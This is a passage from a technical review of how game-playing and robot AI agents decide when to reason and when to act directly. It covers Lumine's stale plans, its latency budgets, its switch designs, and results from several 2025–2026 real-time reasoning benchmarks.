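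Training a switch would be harder in a game than in text. In text, a model can answer the same question with and without thinking, and each answer can be scored as soon as it is complete. In a game, researchers would need to copy the game state, play on from the copies in each mode, and compare the results. With four copies per mode and 20 seconds of play from each, one comparison would take 160 seconds of game time. An emulator makes this copying easy, but an online game like Genshin Impact does not.

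The alternative is to let the agent play normally and work out afterwards which choices helped. *GROW* does this for actions by giving every step in a successful attempt a share of the final reward:

reward at step t = 0.995^(H − t)

H is the number of steps in the attempt, and unsuccessful attempts receive nothing. In a successful attempt, the last step receives 1 and a step 200 steps earlier receives about 0.37. Applied to a switch, this formula would give a pointless thought just before the end more credit than an earlier thought that led to the right route. It also counts steps instead of seconds, so if the game waited for the agent, reasoning would carry no penalty and the switch could drift towards always reasoning.

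It's also unclear which learning method would suit a switch. Shi and colleagues found that GRPO, which compares attempts within a group, learned poorly over long stretches of Super Mario Land. They did better with PPO, an older method, and a small network that estimates at each turn how well the game will go. Wu and colleagues adapted GRPO to split each attempt into individual steps, and their version beat PPO in Minecraft. On text tasks, the hybrid-reasoning models learned their switch with a method based on GRPO, but each task ended after one response.

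### A gate based on unfamiliarity

Izzo and colleagues left their robot models unchanged and placed a separate gate in front of them. The gate uses the first camera image and the instruction to choose whether to act, think or refuse the task.

The gate chooses between reasoning and acting by comparing the model's internal representation of the image and instruction with those from earlier successful attempts. The earlier representations form three clusters, and the gate calculates the distance from the new case to the nearest cluster, adjusting for each cluster's spread. A small network turns this distance into a choice. If the choice is to reason, the model describes the scene and suggests subgoals. The gate then adds this text to the instruction and recalculates the distance, and the robot proceeds only if the new distance is small enough.

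To train the network, Izzo and colleagues labelled successful attempts "act" and failed ones "abstain". They had few natural examples of cases that called for thinking, so they made artificial "think" examples by mixing the representations of successes and failures. These mixtures are a weak substitute for knowing whether thinking would help. The formula for choosing the proportions also favours lopsided mixtures. About 41% of the "think" examples would take more than nine-tenths of their content from either the success or the failure, so many of them are very close to an ordinary success or failure.

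The gate was still good at avoiding failure. In simulation, it abstained in 682 attempts, 641 of which would have failed. The robot also completed slightly more tasks, with 23 more successes in 720 attempts for one model and 48 more for another. On a real robot arm, success on partly unfamiliar tasks rose from 36.7% to 50%.

The gate delayed the first movement by 523 ms when it selected direct action and by 1.6 seconds when it selected reasoning. This delay is minor if it happens once per task, but a game agent like Lumine, which runs on a 200 ms cycle, could not fit in a 523 ms check at every step. Izzo and colleagues also note that the gate doesn't react to changes during the task.

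Even a much faster gate would measure the wrong thing for many game decisions. Unfamiliarity is a better guide to whether the model can cope with a situation than to whether its current plan still fits. A player who has just finished a quest in a familiar town needs a new plan, although nothing on the screen is unusual, while a player in a strange-looking cave may not need to think at all if the path runs straight through it. Abstaining is also less useful in a game, where standing still can be as dangerous as making a mistake.

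### Letting the operator choose

A person can also choose the mode. In *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) trained robot models on three formats, each with its own marker. In "act" mode the model produces an action directly, in "think" mode it writes a thought first, and in "follow" mode it carries out a detailed instruction from someone else. Half of the training examples used the "think" format, and a quarter used each of the other two. The operator selects a mode at the start of the task, and it stays the same throughout.

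When an operator chooses between reasoning and direct action before the task starts, the choice takes no computing time, and the model can't fall into always picking the same mode because it doesn't make the choice. But the mode can't change in response to anything that happens during the task. An operator who expects one difficult moment must either accept slow reasoning throughout or go without reasoning at that moment.

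The robot may not need to write its thoughts at all. Learning from thoughts seems to have improved the model's actions even when it didn't write any. On three of the hardest simulated tasks, the model performed about as well in "act" mode as in "think" mode. Across nine tasks, it generally did better acting directly than models that always wrote thoughts, and those models were three times slower. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 63% of attempts, compared with 41% for a model without this training.

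This means a hybrid agent's advantage over an agent trained only on actions could come from the thoughts in its training data rather than the thoughts it writes during play. A fairer comparison would run the same trained hybrid with and without thinking. Mazzaglia and colleagues caution that their tasks mainly involve moving and stacking objects, and they expect written thoughts to help more on tasks that need memory or more advanced reasoning. They also found that performance could improve when a program with access to the simulator supplied the thoughts, so the model's own thoughts may not have been good enough to help on those tasks.

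### Answering first, then thinking

*You Only Think Once* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's quick answers to decide whether it should think. The method is for questions about still images, mostly mathematics problems with diagrams. The model answers directly up to four times, and a small classifier reads its internal state to estimate the probability that each answer is right. The method adds up the probabilities of matching answers and accepts an answer as soon as its total reaches 2.

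For example, if three matching answers have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the probabilities add up to 2.1, so the model doesn't need to think. Since no probability reaches 1, at least three answers have to agree. If four attempts don't settle the question, the model starts a single long thought. A second classifier monitors this thought and stops it if the estimated chance of success falls below 11.8%. If the thought is stopped, the model returns to direct answers, up to eight in total. If the thought finishes with an answer, that answer counts as one more vote.

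Both classifiers are simple and leave the model unchanged. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the method solved 57.3% of problems on the MathVision benchmark, compared with 40.1% when the model always thought. Much of the improvement came from dealing with thoughts that repeated themselves or reached the length limit. The full method generated about 54,000 tokens per problem, more than twice as many as always thinking, but another setting reached 53% while using no more tokens than always thinking. About one in ten of the thoughts the monitor stopped would have ended in the right answer.

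The same approach would have trouble in a game, where the quick answers may split between equally good actions, such as going left or right around a rock. The vote then won't settle, and the agent will stop to think about a choice that doesn't matter. The vote may also settle when the agent needs to think again, because an agent with an outdated plan may give quick answers that all agree on running towards the old destination.

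Time is another obstacle. At Lumine's speed, reading a frame and writing three complete actions in sequence would take about 230 ms, which is longer than a step. Generating the actions in parallel, as Tan, Wang and colleagues do with their first answers, would help. Their monitor is less useful here because its earliest reported results come after 1,000 tokens, while the thoughts in Lumine's training data average 37 tokens.

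### When a thought is worth the delay

A simple calculation shows what a good switch would have to estimate. Let q be the probability that the agent's plan is stale, meaning that it is finished or no longer fits. The numbers below are invented, although the delay is close to Lumine's:

- Reasoning repairs a stale plan 90% of the time, and each repair saves 20 seconds.
- Writing the thought costs 0.12 seconds.
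- If the plan was sound, reasoning has a 1% chance of causing an error that costs 5 seconds.

The expected saving is 0.9 × 20 × q, or 18q seconds. The expected cost is the delay plus the risk of spoiling a sound plan, which is 0.01 × 5 × (1 − q) seconds. The agent should therefore reason when:

18q > 0.12 + 0.05(1 − q)

This simplifies to 18.05q > 0.17, so the threshold is about 0.94%. At that point, the agent should reason even though only about one thought in 106 would find a stale plan. The threshold is so low because, in this example, missing a stale plan does far more harm than an unnecessary thought.

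A longer delay raises the threshold. If d is the delay in seconds, the threshold is (d + 0.05) / 18.05.

| Delay | Reason if the chance of a stale plan is above |
|---|---|
| 0.12 seconds | 0.94% |
| 0.5 seconds | 3.0% |
| 1.6 seconds | 9.1% |
| 5 seconds | 28% |
| 18 seconds or more | Never |

An 18-second delay uses up all the time that reasoning can be expected to save, even if the plan is certainly stale. An agent that could keep acting while it reasoned would lose less time, so its threshold would be lower.

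A short pause can also set the agent back by longer than the pause lasts. Suppose that pausing for 0.12 seconds in a fight brings a 10% chance of a hit that sets the agent back 5 seconds. This adds 0.5 seconds to the expected time lost and raises the threshold to 3.7%. The agent should therefore reason less readily during a fight than on an empty road, unless the fight makes the plan much more likely to be stale.

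The 20-second saving assumes that the agent would otherwise follow the stale plan for a long time. If the agent is likely to reason again soon, reasoning now saves much less time. For example, if the next thought would come 3.2 seconds later and fix the problem, reasoning now saves only 3.2 seconds, and the threshold rises to 5.8%. Keeping the 0.94% threshold in that case would make the agent reason far too often. If plans went stale about once every 20 seconds without any visible sign, the probability of a stale plan would pass 0.94% within a single 200 ms step, and the agent would reason at every step.

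None of the switches described here estimates q directly. Lumine's thought marker comes closest because it responds to the current frame at every step, but it estimates the probability that an annotator would have written a thought. Developers who wanted to apply the rule would first have to measure how often plans are stale when the marker has a given probability. They would need many examples near the threshold, where the difference between a 0.5% and a 2% chance of a stale plan decides whether the agent should stop to think.

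## Keeping and replacing the plan when the game changes

A reasoning trace is the agent's plan until the agent writes another. The plan will eventually stop fitting the game, and the agent has to notice and write a better one.

### What happens to a trace after the agent writes it

Lumine keeps its latest reasoning trace in its record under the heading "Current Objective", before the recent frames and actions. When the record reaches its limit of 20 frames, Lumine drops the oldest frame but keeps the trace. When Lumine writes a new trace, it replaces the old one and clears the frames.

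The frames therefore cover four seconds at most, and Lumine retains anything older only if it is in the latest trace. This applies even to the overall task. Tan and colleagues began each storyline run with the instruction "Complete the main storyline mission", but Lumine's first trace replaced it. From then on, Lumine had to restate the mission in each new trace to retain it.

Lumine wrote 593 traces during its 56-minute run through the opening act, or one every 5.7 seconds on average. It keeps each frame for only four seconds, so the frames that led to one trace are often gone by the time it writes the next.

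Keeping more frames would not necessarily help. When Tan and colleagues tested the instruction-following version of Lumine with records of different lengths, it did best with 10 frames and got worse with more. They suggest this is because most of its training clips were shorter than 20 frames. Lumine also saves time by reusing earlier computation as old frames drop out, but this made it play worse on long tasks until Tan and colleagues combined it with regular clearing of the record.

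Game-TARS keeps its traces for much longer. It keeps recent steps in full within a window of 32,000 tokens. When a step leaves the window, it deletes the frame and keeps only the thought, if there was one. *Game-TARS* reports that this extends the agent's memory to more than 2,000 steps.

The saving is large because images use so many tokens. At the size of Lumine's frames, 2,000 frames would need about 2.4 million tokens, while the thoughts from those steps would need only about 4,600 if one step in 16 had a 37-token thought. But at the 50 to 100 ms intervals in Game-TARS's training data, 2,000 steps last 100 to 200 seconds, far shorter than an hour-long mission.

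Under this design, a step without a thought eventually leaves no record. If Game-TARS runs past a shop without writing about it, its memory will later contain nothing about the shop. The switch therefore affects what stays in the agent's memory as well as how quickly it acts.

### Why acting directly keeps the old plan

Lumine's plan at any step follows a simple rule:

current plan = the new trace if Lumine writes one, and the previous plan if it doesn't

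An agent that decides not to reason therefore also decides to keep its old plan. Lumine skipped reasoning at about 27 of every 28 steps in the opening act. Its prompt encourages this with an instruction to act directly as long as the situation still fits the earlier analysis.

Lumine has no way to drop a plan without writing another. If it finishes a task and then acts directly, the finished task remains its current objective. It can still respond to something the plan doesn't cover, such as an attack, because its actions also depend on recent frames, but the old objective remains after the attack ends.

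This helps if the interruption was short and the objective still makes sense. If Lumine does write a trace about the attack, that trace replaces the plan for the journey, so it must also include the character's destination. Game-TARS doesn't have this problem because the earlier trace stays in its record, but it has to identify which of several old plans still applies.

### A completed task

The invented example below uses Lumine's 200 ms steps. The agent's current trace is "The gate is shut, but there's a lever on the wall. I'll pull the lever."

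| Time | What the frame shows | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The lever is within reach, with a prompt to press F | Acts directly: presses F |
| 0.2 s | The lever is moving, but the gate is still shut | Acts directly: presses nothing |
| 0.4 s | The gate is rising on the left | Writes a new trace: "The lever worked and the gate is opening. The quest marker is on the far side. I'll go through and follow it." Then starts turning left |
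| 0.6 s | The open gate is near the left edge of the view | Acts directly: keeps turning left |
| 0.8 s | The gate is in the middle of the view | Acts directly: holds W |

The gate's movement at 0.4 seconds is the evidence that the task is complete. Pressing F doesn't prove this, because the key press could fail or the lever could do something else. If the agent declared success at 0.2 seconds and the gate stayed shut, the agent would follow a plan that assumed the gate was open and walk into it.

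Writing nothing at 0.4 seconds would also cause trouble, because "I'll pull the lever" would remain the objective and the agent might press F again and close the gate.

The new trace clears the frames that showed the lever. If the gate later closes, the agent's only record of how to open it will be the words "the lever worked", until the next trace replaces them.

### A sudden danger

*Game-TARS* includes a log of the agent playing Temple Run, in which a character runs along a track full of obstacles. The table shows part of the log, with the traces shortened.

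| Step | Trace | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | There are diamonds and stone pillars ahead; avoid the pillars and jump over the diamonds | Nothing |
| 53 | There is a gap ahead; move right or fall | Right |
| 67 | None | Left |
| 82 | None | Jump |
| 109 | None | Jump |

The plan from step 37 covers pillars and diamonds. At step 53 the frame shows a gap, which the plan doesn't cover, so the agent writes a trace that identifies the danger and the key to press, then presses that key in the same step.

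The later actions don't follow from the trace about the gap. The log skips some steps, so there may be other traces in between, but at the steps shown the agent moved left and jumped twice without writing a trace. Its general instructions to avoid obstacles still applied, and the frame may have been enough to choose the right key. The frame may also have been enough at the gap, so we can't tell from the log whether the trace at step 53 was necessary.

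The trace also took no game time, because the developers paused these browser games while the model worked. In a game that keeps running, the character could fall into a gap before a slow agent finishes planning how to cross it.

A plan can become outdated while the agent is still writing it. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls this the "stale state problem" and illustrates it with Frogger, where the agent has to avoid collisions. The paper proposes adding new frames to the model's input as it reasons, so that it can revise the plan before acting.

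*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, adds a separate "watcher" that can interrupt the model's reasoning or cancel an outdated action. In a whack-a-mole game, the agent saw a mole in the centre hole at 4.9 seconds and prepared to click it. By 9.7 seconds the mole had moved, so the watcher cancelled the click. The agent looked again, found the mole in another hole and hit it. The agent completed this task in all three runs with the watcher and failed every run without it.

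### How Lumine lost its way

In one run, Lumine fell off a platform on its way to the Knights' Headquarters. The game's guidance would have shown it the way back, but Lumine never produced a reasoning trace that called for using that guidance. It wandered around the city until time ran out, though Tan and colleagues think it would probably have found the route eventually.

The fall changed what Lumine needed to do, but Lumine missed the transition and didn't update its plan to match. A rule forced it to write a trace after 100 steps without one, so it presumably wrote other traces while it wandered, but they didn't lead it to the guidance.

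In a longer failure, Lumine accidentally turned off tracking for its quest while travelling through Liyue, a region absent from its training data. It opened the quest menu to turn tracking back on, but it moved the mouse while clicking, so the game registered a drag and tracking stayed off. Lumine wrongly assumed that the click had worked, closed the menu and explored aimlessly for about two hours. It then reopened the menu, turned tracking on and completed the mission.

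More frequent reasoning would not necessarily have prevented this. Lumine was forced to produce a trace at least every 20 seconds or so, which comes to about 360 traces in two hours, and for most of that time none of them solved the problem. It needed to check the result of its click before closing the menu. Once the menu was closed, the main evidence was a missing quest marker, which is harder to notice than something new appearing on the screen.

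Reasoning can even cause this kind of error. When Game-TARS had to reason at every step in the shooting game Doom, it sometimes concluded that it had already achieved a goal and stopped acting too early.

When the game changes, an agent needs to be able to return to a task it has already finished, as a robot did in *PRTS* (2026). After the robot had assembled a set of gears, people moved one gear back to where it had started. The robot detected the change and put the gear in place again.

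Lumine also abandoned correct plans. In one place, a wall blocked the way to the quest marker, and the character had to take a wind current on the right to get around it. Lumine would start the detour, then turn back to the wall because the marker still pointed that way. In another mission with three markers, it went back and forth between them. Tan and colleagues attribute both problems to Lumine's four-second memory.

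Noticing once that the direct path is blocked isn't enough to complete a detour. Suppose the detour takes a minute, long enough for about ten traces at Lumine's average rate. If each trace has a 90% chance of repeating that the path is blocked, the chance that all ten repeat it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Once a trace omits this and the frames showing the wall are gone, heading straight for the marker looks sensible. The new trace may describe the screen accurately and still send the character the wrong way.

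These failures need different remedies. Reasoning sooner could have helped after the fall, and checking the menu would have caught the failed click. For the detour, Lumine needed to keep the fact about the wall until the character was past it.

### Forced reasoning after 100 steps

The 100-step rule, which lets Lumine go 20 seconds without a reasoning trace, should rarely matter in ordinary play. If Lumine had the same 1 in 28 chance of reasoning at every step, its chance of going 100 steps without a trace would be (27/28)^100, or about 2.6%. Real traces probably cluster around busy moments, so long gaps may be more common than this estimate suggests.

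The rule is most useful when the character is stuck. While the character pushes against a wall, the model receives nearly the same picture at every step, so nothing new prompts it to reason. If the probability of the thought marker is very low in that situation, it may stay low for as long as the character keeps pushing, but a timer makes the model reason anyway.

Lumine's training may make such waits more likely. Each example in its final round of training with frame history began just after a thought and ended at the next one, or after 20 frames (four seconds) if no new thought had occurred. If this description is exact, Lumine never practised choosing whether to reason when its last thought was more than four seconds old.

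A 20-second timer is far too long in a fight. An enemy can attack several times before it runs out, so the agent has to rely on its direct actions or on the model starting to reason on its own before then. A much shorter timer would interrupt routine play and might still run out too late to respond to an attack.

The timer also measures only how long Lumine has gone without writing a trace. Even a trace that repeats a bad plan resets it, so an agent that writes "I'll keep looking for the way back" every ten seconds will never trigger the rule.

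*RTSGameBench* (2026), a benchmark based on strategy games, uses events as well as time to determine when plans change. The model gives each group of units a sequence of commands, each lasting until a condition is met, such as the group's average health falling below a chosen level. Separate triggers force the model to make a new plan after sudden changes. A health trigger would respond much faster in a fight than Lumine's timer, but Lumine would have to read the health bar from the screen, while the controller in *RTSGameBench* can read exact values from the game.

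### Recovery in game studies from 2026

Several game studies from 2026 test whether agents recover when something goes wrong. In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt parts of Grand Theft Auto V missions as tasks for six general-purpose models. They looked for the first relevant error in each of 900 attempts, and identified and classified it in 565. GPT-6-Astra was making progress again within ten decisions in 65.7% of these cases and GPT-6.1-Sol in 49.3%, but the other four models did so in only 22% to 26%.

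These were the models' own errors, such as steering too late, so the results don't show how well the models would handle a new goal or an ambush. The game also paused while they reasoned.

Chen and colleagues found that written summaries could both help and hurt. In one task, GPT-6-Astra remembered that its first approach to a motorcycle had been blocked and tried another, as Lumine failed to do at the wall. But Kimi-K3, which had correctly identified that it needed to reach a rooftop, replaced that goal with a driving goal after its history was compressed. The rooftop goal later disappeared from its summary.

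*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a change that is not shown to the player. In Bolt Unscrew, the player moves screws between holes to release boards. Filling the last free hole without releasing a board makes the puzzle impossible, but the game only rejects further moves.

Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 of these dead ends. Without help, it recovered in only 8 runs, and in two-thirds of runs it attributed the rejected moves to errors such as missed clicks. When they told it that the board required recovery, it recovered in 23 of 24. It could restart the puzzle but usually failed to detect when a restart was needed. Lumine made the opposite mistake in the quest menu, where it treated a failed click as successful.

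Recovering didn't give the model a better plan. It made another 72 attempts from a restarted board, with either no memory of its earlier failure, the full history or a summary it had written itself. It never completed the level, and 79% of attempts across the three conditions ended in the same dead end as before. Keeping a trace for thousands of steps is of little use if its explanation is wrong. In its 24 summaries, the model never identified the lack of free holes as the cause, and in 15 it advised resuming the failed attempt.

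Keeping the original frames can help when the written notes are incomplete. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) stored every frame so that the model could look back at any of them, and tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. With written notes but no stored frames, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.05 on a scale that compares its number of actions with that of first-time human players. Adding the stored frames and a tool for inspecting them raised the score to 94.10. Looking back takes extra time, though, which would be a bigger problem in an action game.

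None of these three studies tests a hybrid agent, so they can't show whether its switch would respond to an unexpected change. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) changes a game's mechanics but measures recovery after further training, whereas a player who is ambushed has to adapt immediately.

Studies of other agents suggest how to test the switch to a new plan. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) gives robots the same task from the same starting conditions, with and without interruptions or new instructions. *MAP* (2026) moves objects partway through a task and measures whether the agent searches elsewhere and how many more steps it takes. In a game, researchers could load the same save twice, change the goal in one copy, and count the steps until the agent writes a trace that reflects the new goal.

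They would also need to know whether the agent lacked information or failed to use what it had. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compares language-model agents that carry on from a given state with agents that either get a fresh observation or reconsider their plan using their existing record. A fresh look at the quest menu could have shown Lumine that tracking was off. At the wall, reconsidering would have helped only while Lumine's record still showed that the direct path was blocked.

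## Fitting reasoning into a real-time control loop

An agent can reason at the right moment and plan well but still fail because the game has changed before the agent presses a key. Lumine has 200 ms for each step, and Tan and colleagues measured how long each part of a step takes.

### The time budget for one step

The table adds up the stages of a direct step, from sending the frame to having the first keys ready. The time for the last stage is the measured total minus the time for the other stages.

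| Stage | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 6 ms | 6 ms |
| Preparing the image | 6.8 ms | 12.8 ms |
| Turning the image into tokens | 39 ms | 51.8 ms |
| Reading the new tokens | 52 ms | 103.8 ms |
| Writing the mouse movement and the first action chunk | about 10 ms | 113.9 ms |

The gaming computer can start executing an action as soon as it has the mouse movement and the first of the six action chunks. Lumine takes 3.1 ms on average, and 12.4 ms at worst, to generate each later chunk. Since a chunk lasts 33 ms in the game, the next one is ready before the current one ends.

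A direct step leaves 86.1 ms before the deadline. At 3.1 ms per token, Lumine could write 27 more tokens in that time. Two would mark the start and end of the thought, leaving 25 for its text. The thoughts in Lumine's training data average 37 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 12, so only about one in seven would fit if their lengths follow a bell curve. On an average step with a thought, the first keys are ready after 234.0 ms, 34 ms late.

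How long the character stands idle depends on when the gaming computer starts each action. If it waits for the next 200 ms mark, an average reasoning trace leaves the character idle for 34 ms. If it starts as soon as the first chunk arrives, the previous action ends earlier, and the character is idle for the full 120 ms that the trace added.

A single trace delays Lumine only briefly. Including the 15 ms or so needed to write the rest of the action, a step takes about 250 ms with a trace and about 130 ms without one. If the server handles one frame at a time, the step after a trace starts 50 ms late but still finishes within its own 200 ms window. If every step included a trace, Lumine could complete only four steps a second and would have to skip frames to keep up with the game.

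The total delay over a run also depends on how often Lumine reasons. Tan and colleagues report 593 reasoning traces and a time of 56 minutes. If both figures describe the same run, Lumine reasoned once every 5.7 seconds, or at 3.5% of about 16,800 steps. An average trace at every step would have added more than half an hour of delay.

The next table keeps the number of traces at 593 and changes their length.

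| Extra tokens per trace | Added delay | Delay in 200 ms steps | Total over 593 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 84 ms | 0.4 | 50 seconds |
| 38 (about the average) | 118 ms | 0.6 | 70 seconds |
| 100 | 310 ms | 1.6 | 3 minutes |
| 400 | 1.24 seconds | 6.2 | 12 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.1 seconds | 15.5 | 31 minutes |

At its actual length and frequency, Lumine's reasoning adds about 2% to the run's duration. A 400-token trace would take 1.24 seconds, during which the game would produce six new frames. Reasoning during play is practical for Lumine only because its traces are short as well as rare.

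### Making the model fast enough

Tan and colleagues made Lumine 25.3 times faster than their unoptimised version on a typical 20-token action with 20 frames in the record. This implies that the original took roughly three seconds to act.

Part of the saving comes from not reprocessing old frames. A language model computes intermediate results for each token and can store them in a *cache*. With 20 frames in its record, Lumine has about 24,000 image tokens in context, but it only needs to process the 1,200 or so from the newest frame. At 52 ms a frame, reprocessing all 20 would take more than a second.

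Dropping the oldest frame from a cache can destabilise a model, because models tend to rely heavily on the first tokens in their input. Lumine uses StreamingLLM, which keeps the opening prompt in the cache permanently and drops older frames after it as new ones arrive. Clearing the frames after each new trace limits how much dropping them harms long tasks.

*Speculative decoding* also saves time. A system guesses upcoming tokens, and the model checks the guesses. Many systems use a second, smaller model to make the guesses, but Lumine doesn't need one because its action format is regular. For example, a space always follows the horizontal mouse movement, and a semicolon follows each of the first five key groups. A simple program tracks the position in the string and proposes the separator that should come next. The model can check the separator and produce the token after it in a single pass,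 and a sampling rule keeps the guesses from changing the model's output probabilities.

Lumine needs only 1.02 passes to generate an average action chunk of 1.8 tokens, but it doesn't save passes on reasoning. A step with a reasoning trace has 38.4 more tokens than a direct step and needs 38.4 more passes, or one for each extra token.

The remaining savings come from the hardware and how the model uses it:

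- **Four GPUs:** Lumine's weights are split across four Nvidia H20 chips that work on each token together. The underlying model has four groups of cached results, so each chip holds one.
- **Quantization:** The server stores weights and intermediate values as 8-bit numbers, which reduces both the arithmetic and the data it has to move while reading a frame.
- **Streaming:** Sending the action chunks one by one saves only about 15 ms at Lumine's present speed, but it would matter more for a slower model.
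- **Communication:** The gaming computer compresses each frame as a JPEG and keeps one network connection open throughout.

Tan and colleagues still list real-time inference as a limitation, since one player needs four data-centre GPUs and the delay has not gone away.

### Acting on old frames

Even when Lumine meets every deadline, it acts on slightly outdated frames. If an enemy attacks between frames, the attack won't appear until the next one, up to 200 ms later, and Lumine takes another 114 ms to output its first keys. If the gaming computer starts each action immediately, the response comes 114 to 314 ms after the attack. That is close to human reaction time, but a reasoning trace would increase the delay to between 234 and 434 ms.

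The delay also hides the effects of Lumine's own actions. Tan and colleagues report that when the model moves the mouse, the next frame it receives shows the game before that movement. A version of Lumine that sees only the current frame therefore sends the same movement again, as if the cursor hadn't moved. The cursor overshoots, which makes menu items hard to click. This version also overshoots when it turns the camera.

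The invented example below shows how bad this can get. The target is 100 units to the right of the cursor, and each movement appears two frames after the frame that prompted it.

| Frame | Without memory: cursor seen at | Without memory: movement sent | With memory: cursor seen at | With memory: movement sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| 1 | 0 | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
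| 3 | 200 | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | +100 | 100 | 0 |

Without memory, the agent swings back and forth indefinitely. Clicking at frame 2, when the cursor appears to be on the target, wouldn't help either, because the second movement carries the cursor to 200 before the click takes effect. An agent that remembers its actions can correct for the delay:

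movement to send = target − cursor position in the frame − movement already sent but not yet visible

Lumine doesn't calculate this explicitly. Its record contains its recent actions, and the version with this record moves the cursor and camera much more steadily than the version without it.

Memory can also add delay if the agent has to reread it. *GameWorld* measured this with Qwen3-VL-235B, a general-purpose vision-language model. When the model controlled the keyboard and mouse, adding the last two rounds of play to its input raised the time per step from 7.2 to 12.8 seconds, and its average progress fell from 30.3% to 28.7%. When the model chose from named game actions, the time per step rose from 5.5 to 8.6 seconds and average progress barely changed, from 30.0% to 30.6%.

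### The Real-Time Reasoning Gym

Lumine keeps its reasoning short, but some problems need longer reasoning. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of games to test what happens when an agent reasons for longer than the game allows. The agents are language models that read a text description of the game, so the tests don't measure how well agents interpret images.

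The Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three games, each lasting up to 100 steps:

- In *Freeway*, the agent crosses eight lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. The score depends on how quickly it gets across.
- In *Snake*, the agent steers a growing snake towards food that disappears after a while, avoiding walls, obstacles and its own body.
- In *Overcooked*, the agent prepares soup with a partner that follows its own script.

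The game moves on at a fixed rate whether or not the agent has answered. If no valid action arrives in time, the game uses a default action. In *Freeway* and *Snake*, the character continues in the same direction, and in *Overcooked* it stands still. Continuing can be dangerous, since a snake that keeps going straight will eventually hit a wall.

Wen and colleagues measure time in tokens so that their results don't depend on hardware. The game advances one step for every 32,000 tokens the agent generates at the most relaxed setting, and one step for every 4,000 at the strictest.

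The study compared two basic kinds of agent. The *reactive agent*, DeepSeek-V3, answers within each step without extended reasoning. The *planning agent*, DeepSeek-R1, reasons for as long as it needs while the game continues with default actions, then returns a sequence of actions. In another version of the planning agent, R1 writes a program that chooses an action at each step based on the current state.

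*AgileThinker* combines the two kinds by running both models in parallel. R1 reasons continuously, and near the end of each game step V3 reads the latest state and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses an action. In the Talker and Reasoner design for chatbots, the fast model uses plans that the slow one has already stored. AgileThinker's fast model can also use unfinished reasoning.

In one game of *Snake*, the reactive agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself, colliding three steps later. The planning agent recognised the trap, but it was reasoning about a position from two steps earlier, and the snake had since moved. In AgileThinker, the fast model read the unfinished warning about the trap and turned towards safer food.

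The table gives average scores for the three games at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each agent played each game 32 times at each setting.

| Tokens per game step | Reactive | Planning | Planning with a program | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

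With plenty of time, the planning-only agent scores slightly higher than AgileThinker. Under time pressure, the planning-only agent's score drops sharply because its plans arrive too late to use. The reactive agent's score stays the same because it always answers within 4,000 tokens.

AgileThinker's advantage over the reactive agent grows as the games get harder. With 8,000 tokens per step, its extra planning doesn't help on the easy versions, where it scores 0.88 and the reactive agent scores 0.89. On the hard versions, AgileThinker scores 0.50 and the reactive agent 0.15.

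The programs worked best in *Freeway*, where R1 could write a search through the possible moves. In *Snake*, one program searched only five moves ahead and missed traps beyond that. In *Overcooked*, successive programs sometimes differed on whether to serve a finished soup or start another, so the agent switched back and forth. Any agent that uses code for fast control and keeps rewriting that code risks this kind of inconsistency.

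Wen and colleagues also tried to make R1 reactive by cutting off its reasoning after 4,000 tokens. R1 then scored 0.01 on average, compared with 0.39 for V3, because the cut usually came before it had chosen an action. Gemini 2.5 Flash often exceeded its built-in thinking budget. Developers who want short traces therefore can't simply interrupt a model that has learned to write long ones. Lumine avoids this problem because it was trained on short thoughts.

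AgileThinker runs two models at once, so it might win just by using more computation. Another test limited their combined throughput. With 8,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in *Freeway* and from 0.92 to 0.85 in *Overcooked*, but rose from 0.54 to 0.58 in *Snake*. It still beat both single agents in every game, so extra computation explains only part of its lead.

However, this advantage depends on the token budget, because a partial plan is of little use if the slow model has barely started. On the hard versions of the games with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, AgileThinker averaged 0.55 at 8,000 tokens per step and the reactive agent averaged 0.42. At 4,000 tokens, AgileThinker dropped to 0.39, slightly below the reactive agent.

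Wen and colleagues ran the games against a real clock, using DeepSeek's online service, to check that token counts are a fair substitute for time. Generation time rose almost exactly in line with the number of tokens, at about 47 ms per token. They set each game step to six minutes, enough time to generate roughly 8,000 tokens.

| Agent | *Freeway* | *Snake* | *Overcooked* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
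| Planning | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The ranking holds, but a six-minute step is 1,800 times as long as one of Lumine's. At that speed, even the strictest setting would allow about three minutes per step. The gym shows how a long thought becomes outdated and how a second model can compensate, but it doesn't show whether AgileThinker could play an action game.

None of these agents has a switch, either. Moving Lumine's reasoning to a parallel model could save at most about 70 seconds of a 56-minute run, and the two models would need a way to coordinate. A parallel model would be much easier to justify if Lumine needed 400-token traces, because without one, those traces would leave its character idle for about 12 minutes.

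### Comparing paused and live play

A more direct way to measure how much delay hurts performance is to run the same model on the same game twice, once with the game paused while the model reasons and once without pausing. Two benchmarks come close to this, but neither clearly isolates the effect of delay.

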